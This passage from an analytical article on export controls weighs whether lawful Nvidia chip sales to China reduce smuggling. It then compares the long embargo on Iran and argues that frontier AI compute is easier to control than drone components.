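Lawful chip sales might reduce smuggling, but there is little evidence that they have. The H20 was legal in China throughout 2024, when smugglers probably brought in more than 100,000 better chips. Customers were evidently willing to take a risk for an H100. The H200 should have been a more attractive substitute, since the Institute for Progress estimated that training on it would cost only about 50% more than on the newest American chips. But Beijing blocked most imports, and many H200s are reportedly sitting in Hong Kong, so the chip's effect on smuggling has not been properly tested. By 2025 some smugglers had moved on to Nvidia's B300, which is still banned, and the H200 is a poor replacement for it.

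A drawback of more lawful sales is that they could give China more compute than smugglers had supplied, even if Washington eliminated much of the smuggling. CFR calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029.

### Three decades of embargo on Iran

The embargo on Iran is older and broader than the controls on China. It has raised prices and forced buyers to use slow routes through Dubai and Hong Kong, but it has not stopped Iran from making missiles and drones, and Iran had thousands of them to fire in the 2026 war.

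Frontier AI is an easier target for export controls than simple weapons are. Training a frontier model requires tens of thousands of the newest chips, running together for months in a building that satellites can see. Nearly all of these chips are designed by a few American companies and made in Taiwan. Drones are harder to control because thousands of companies sell the circuits, motors and machine tools needed to build them, and most of these products have innocent uses. If one supplier becomes suspicious, the buyer can go to another or change the design.
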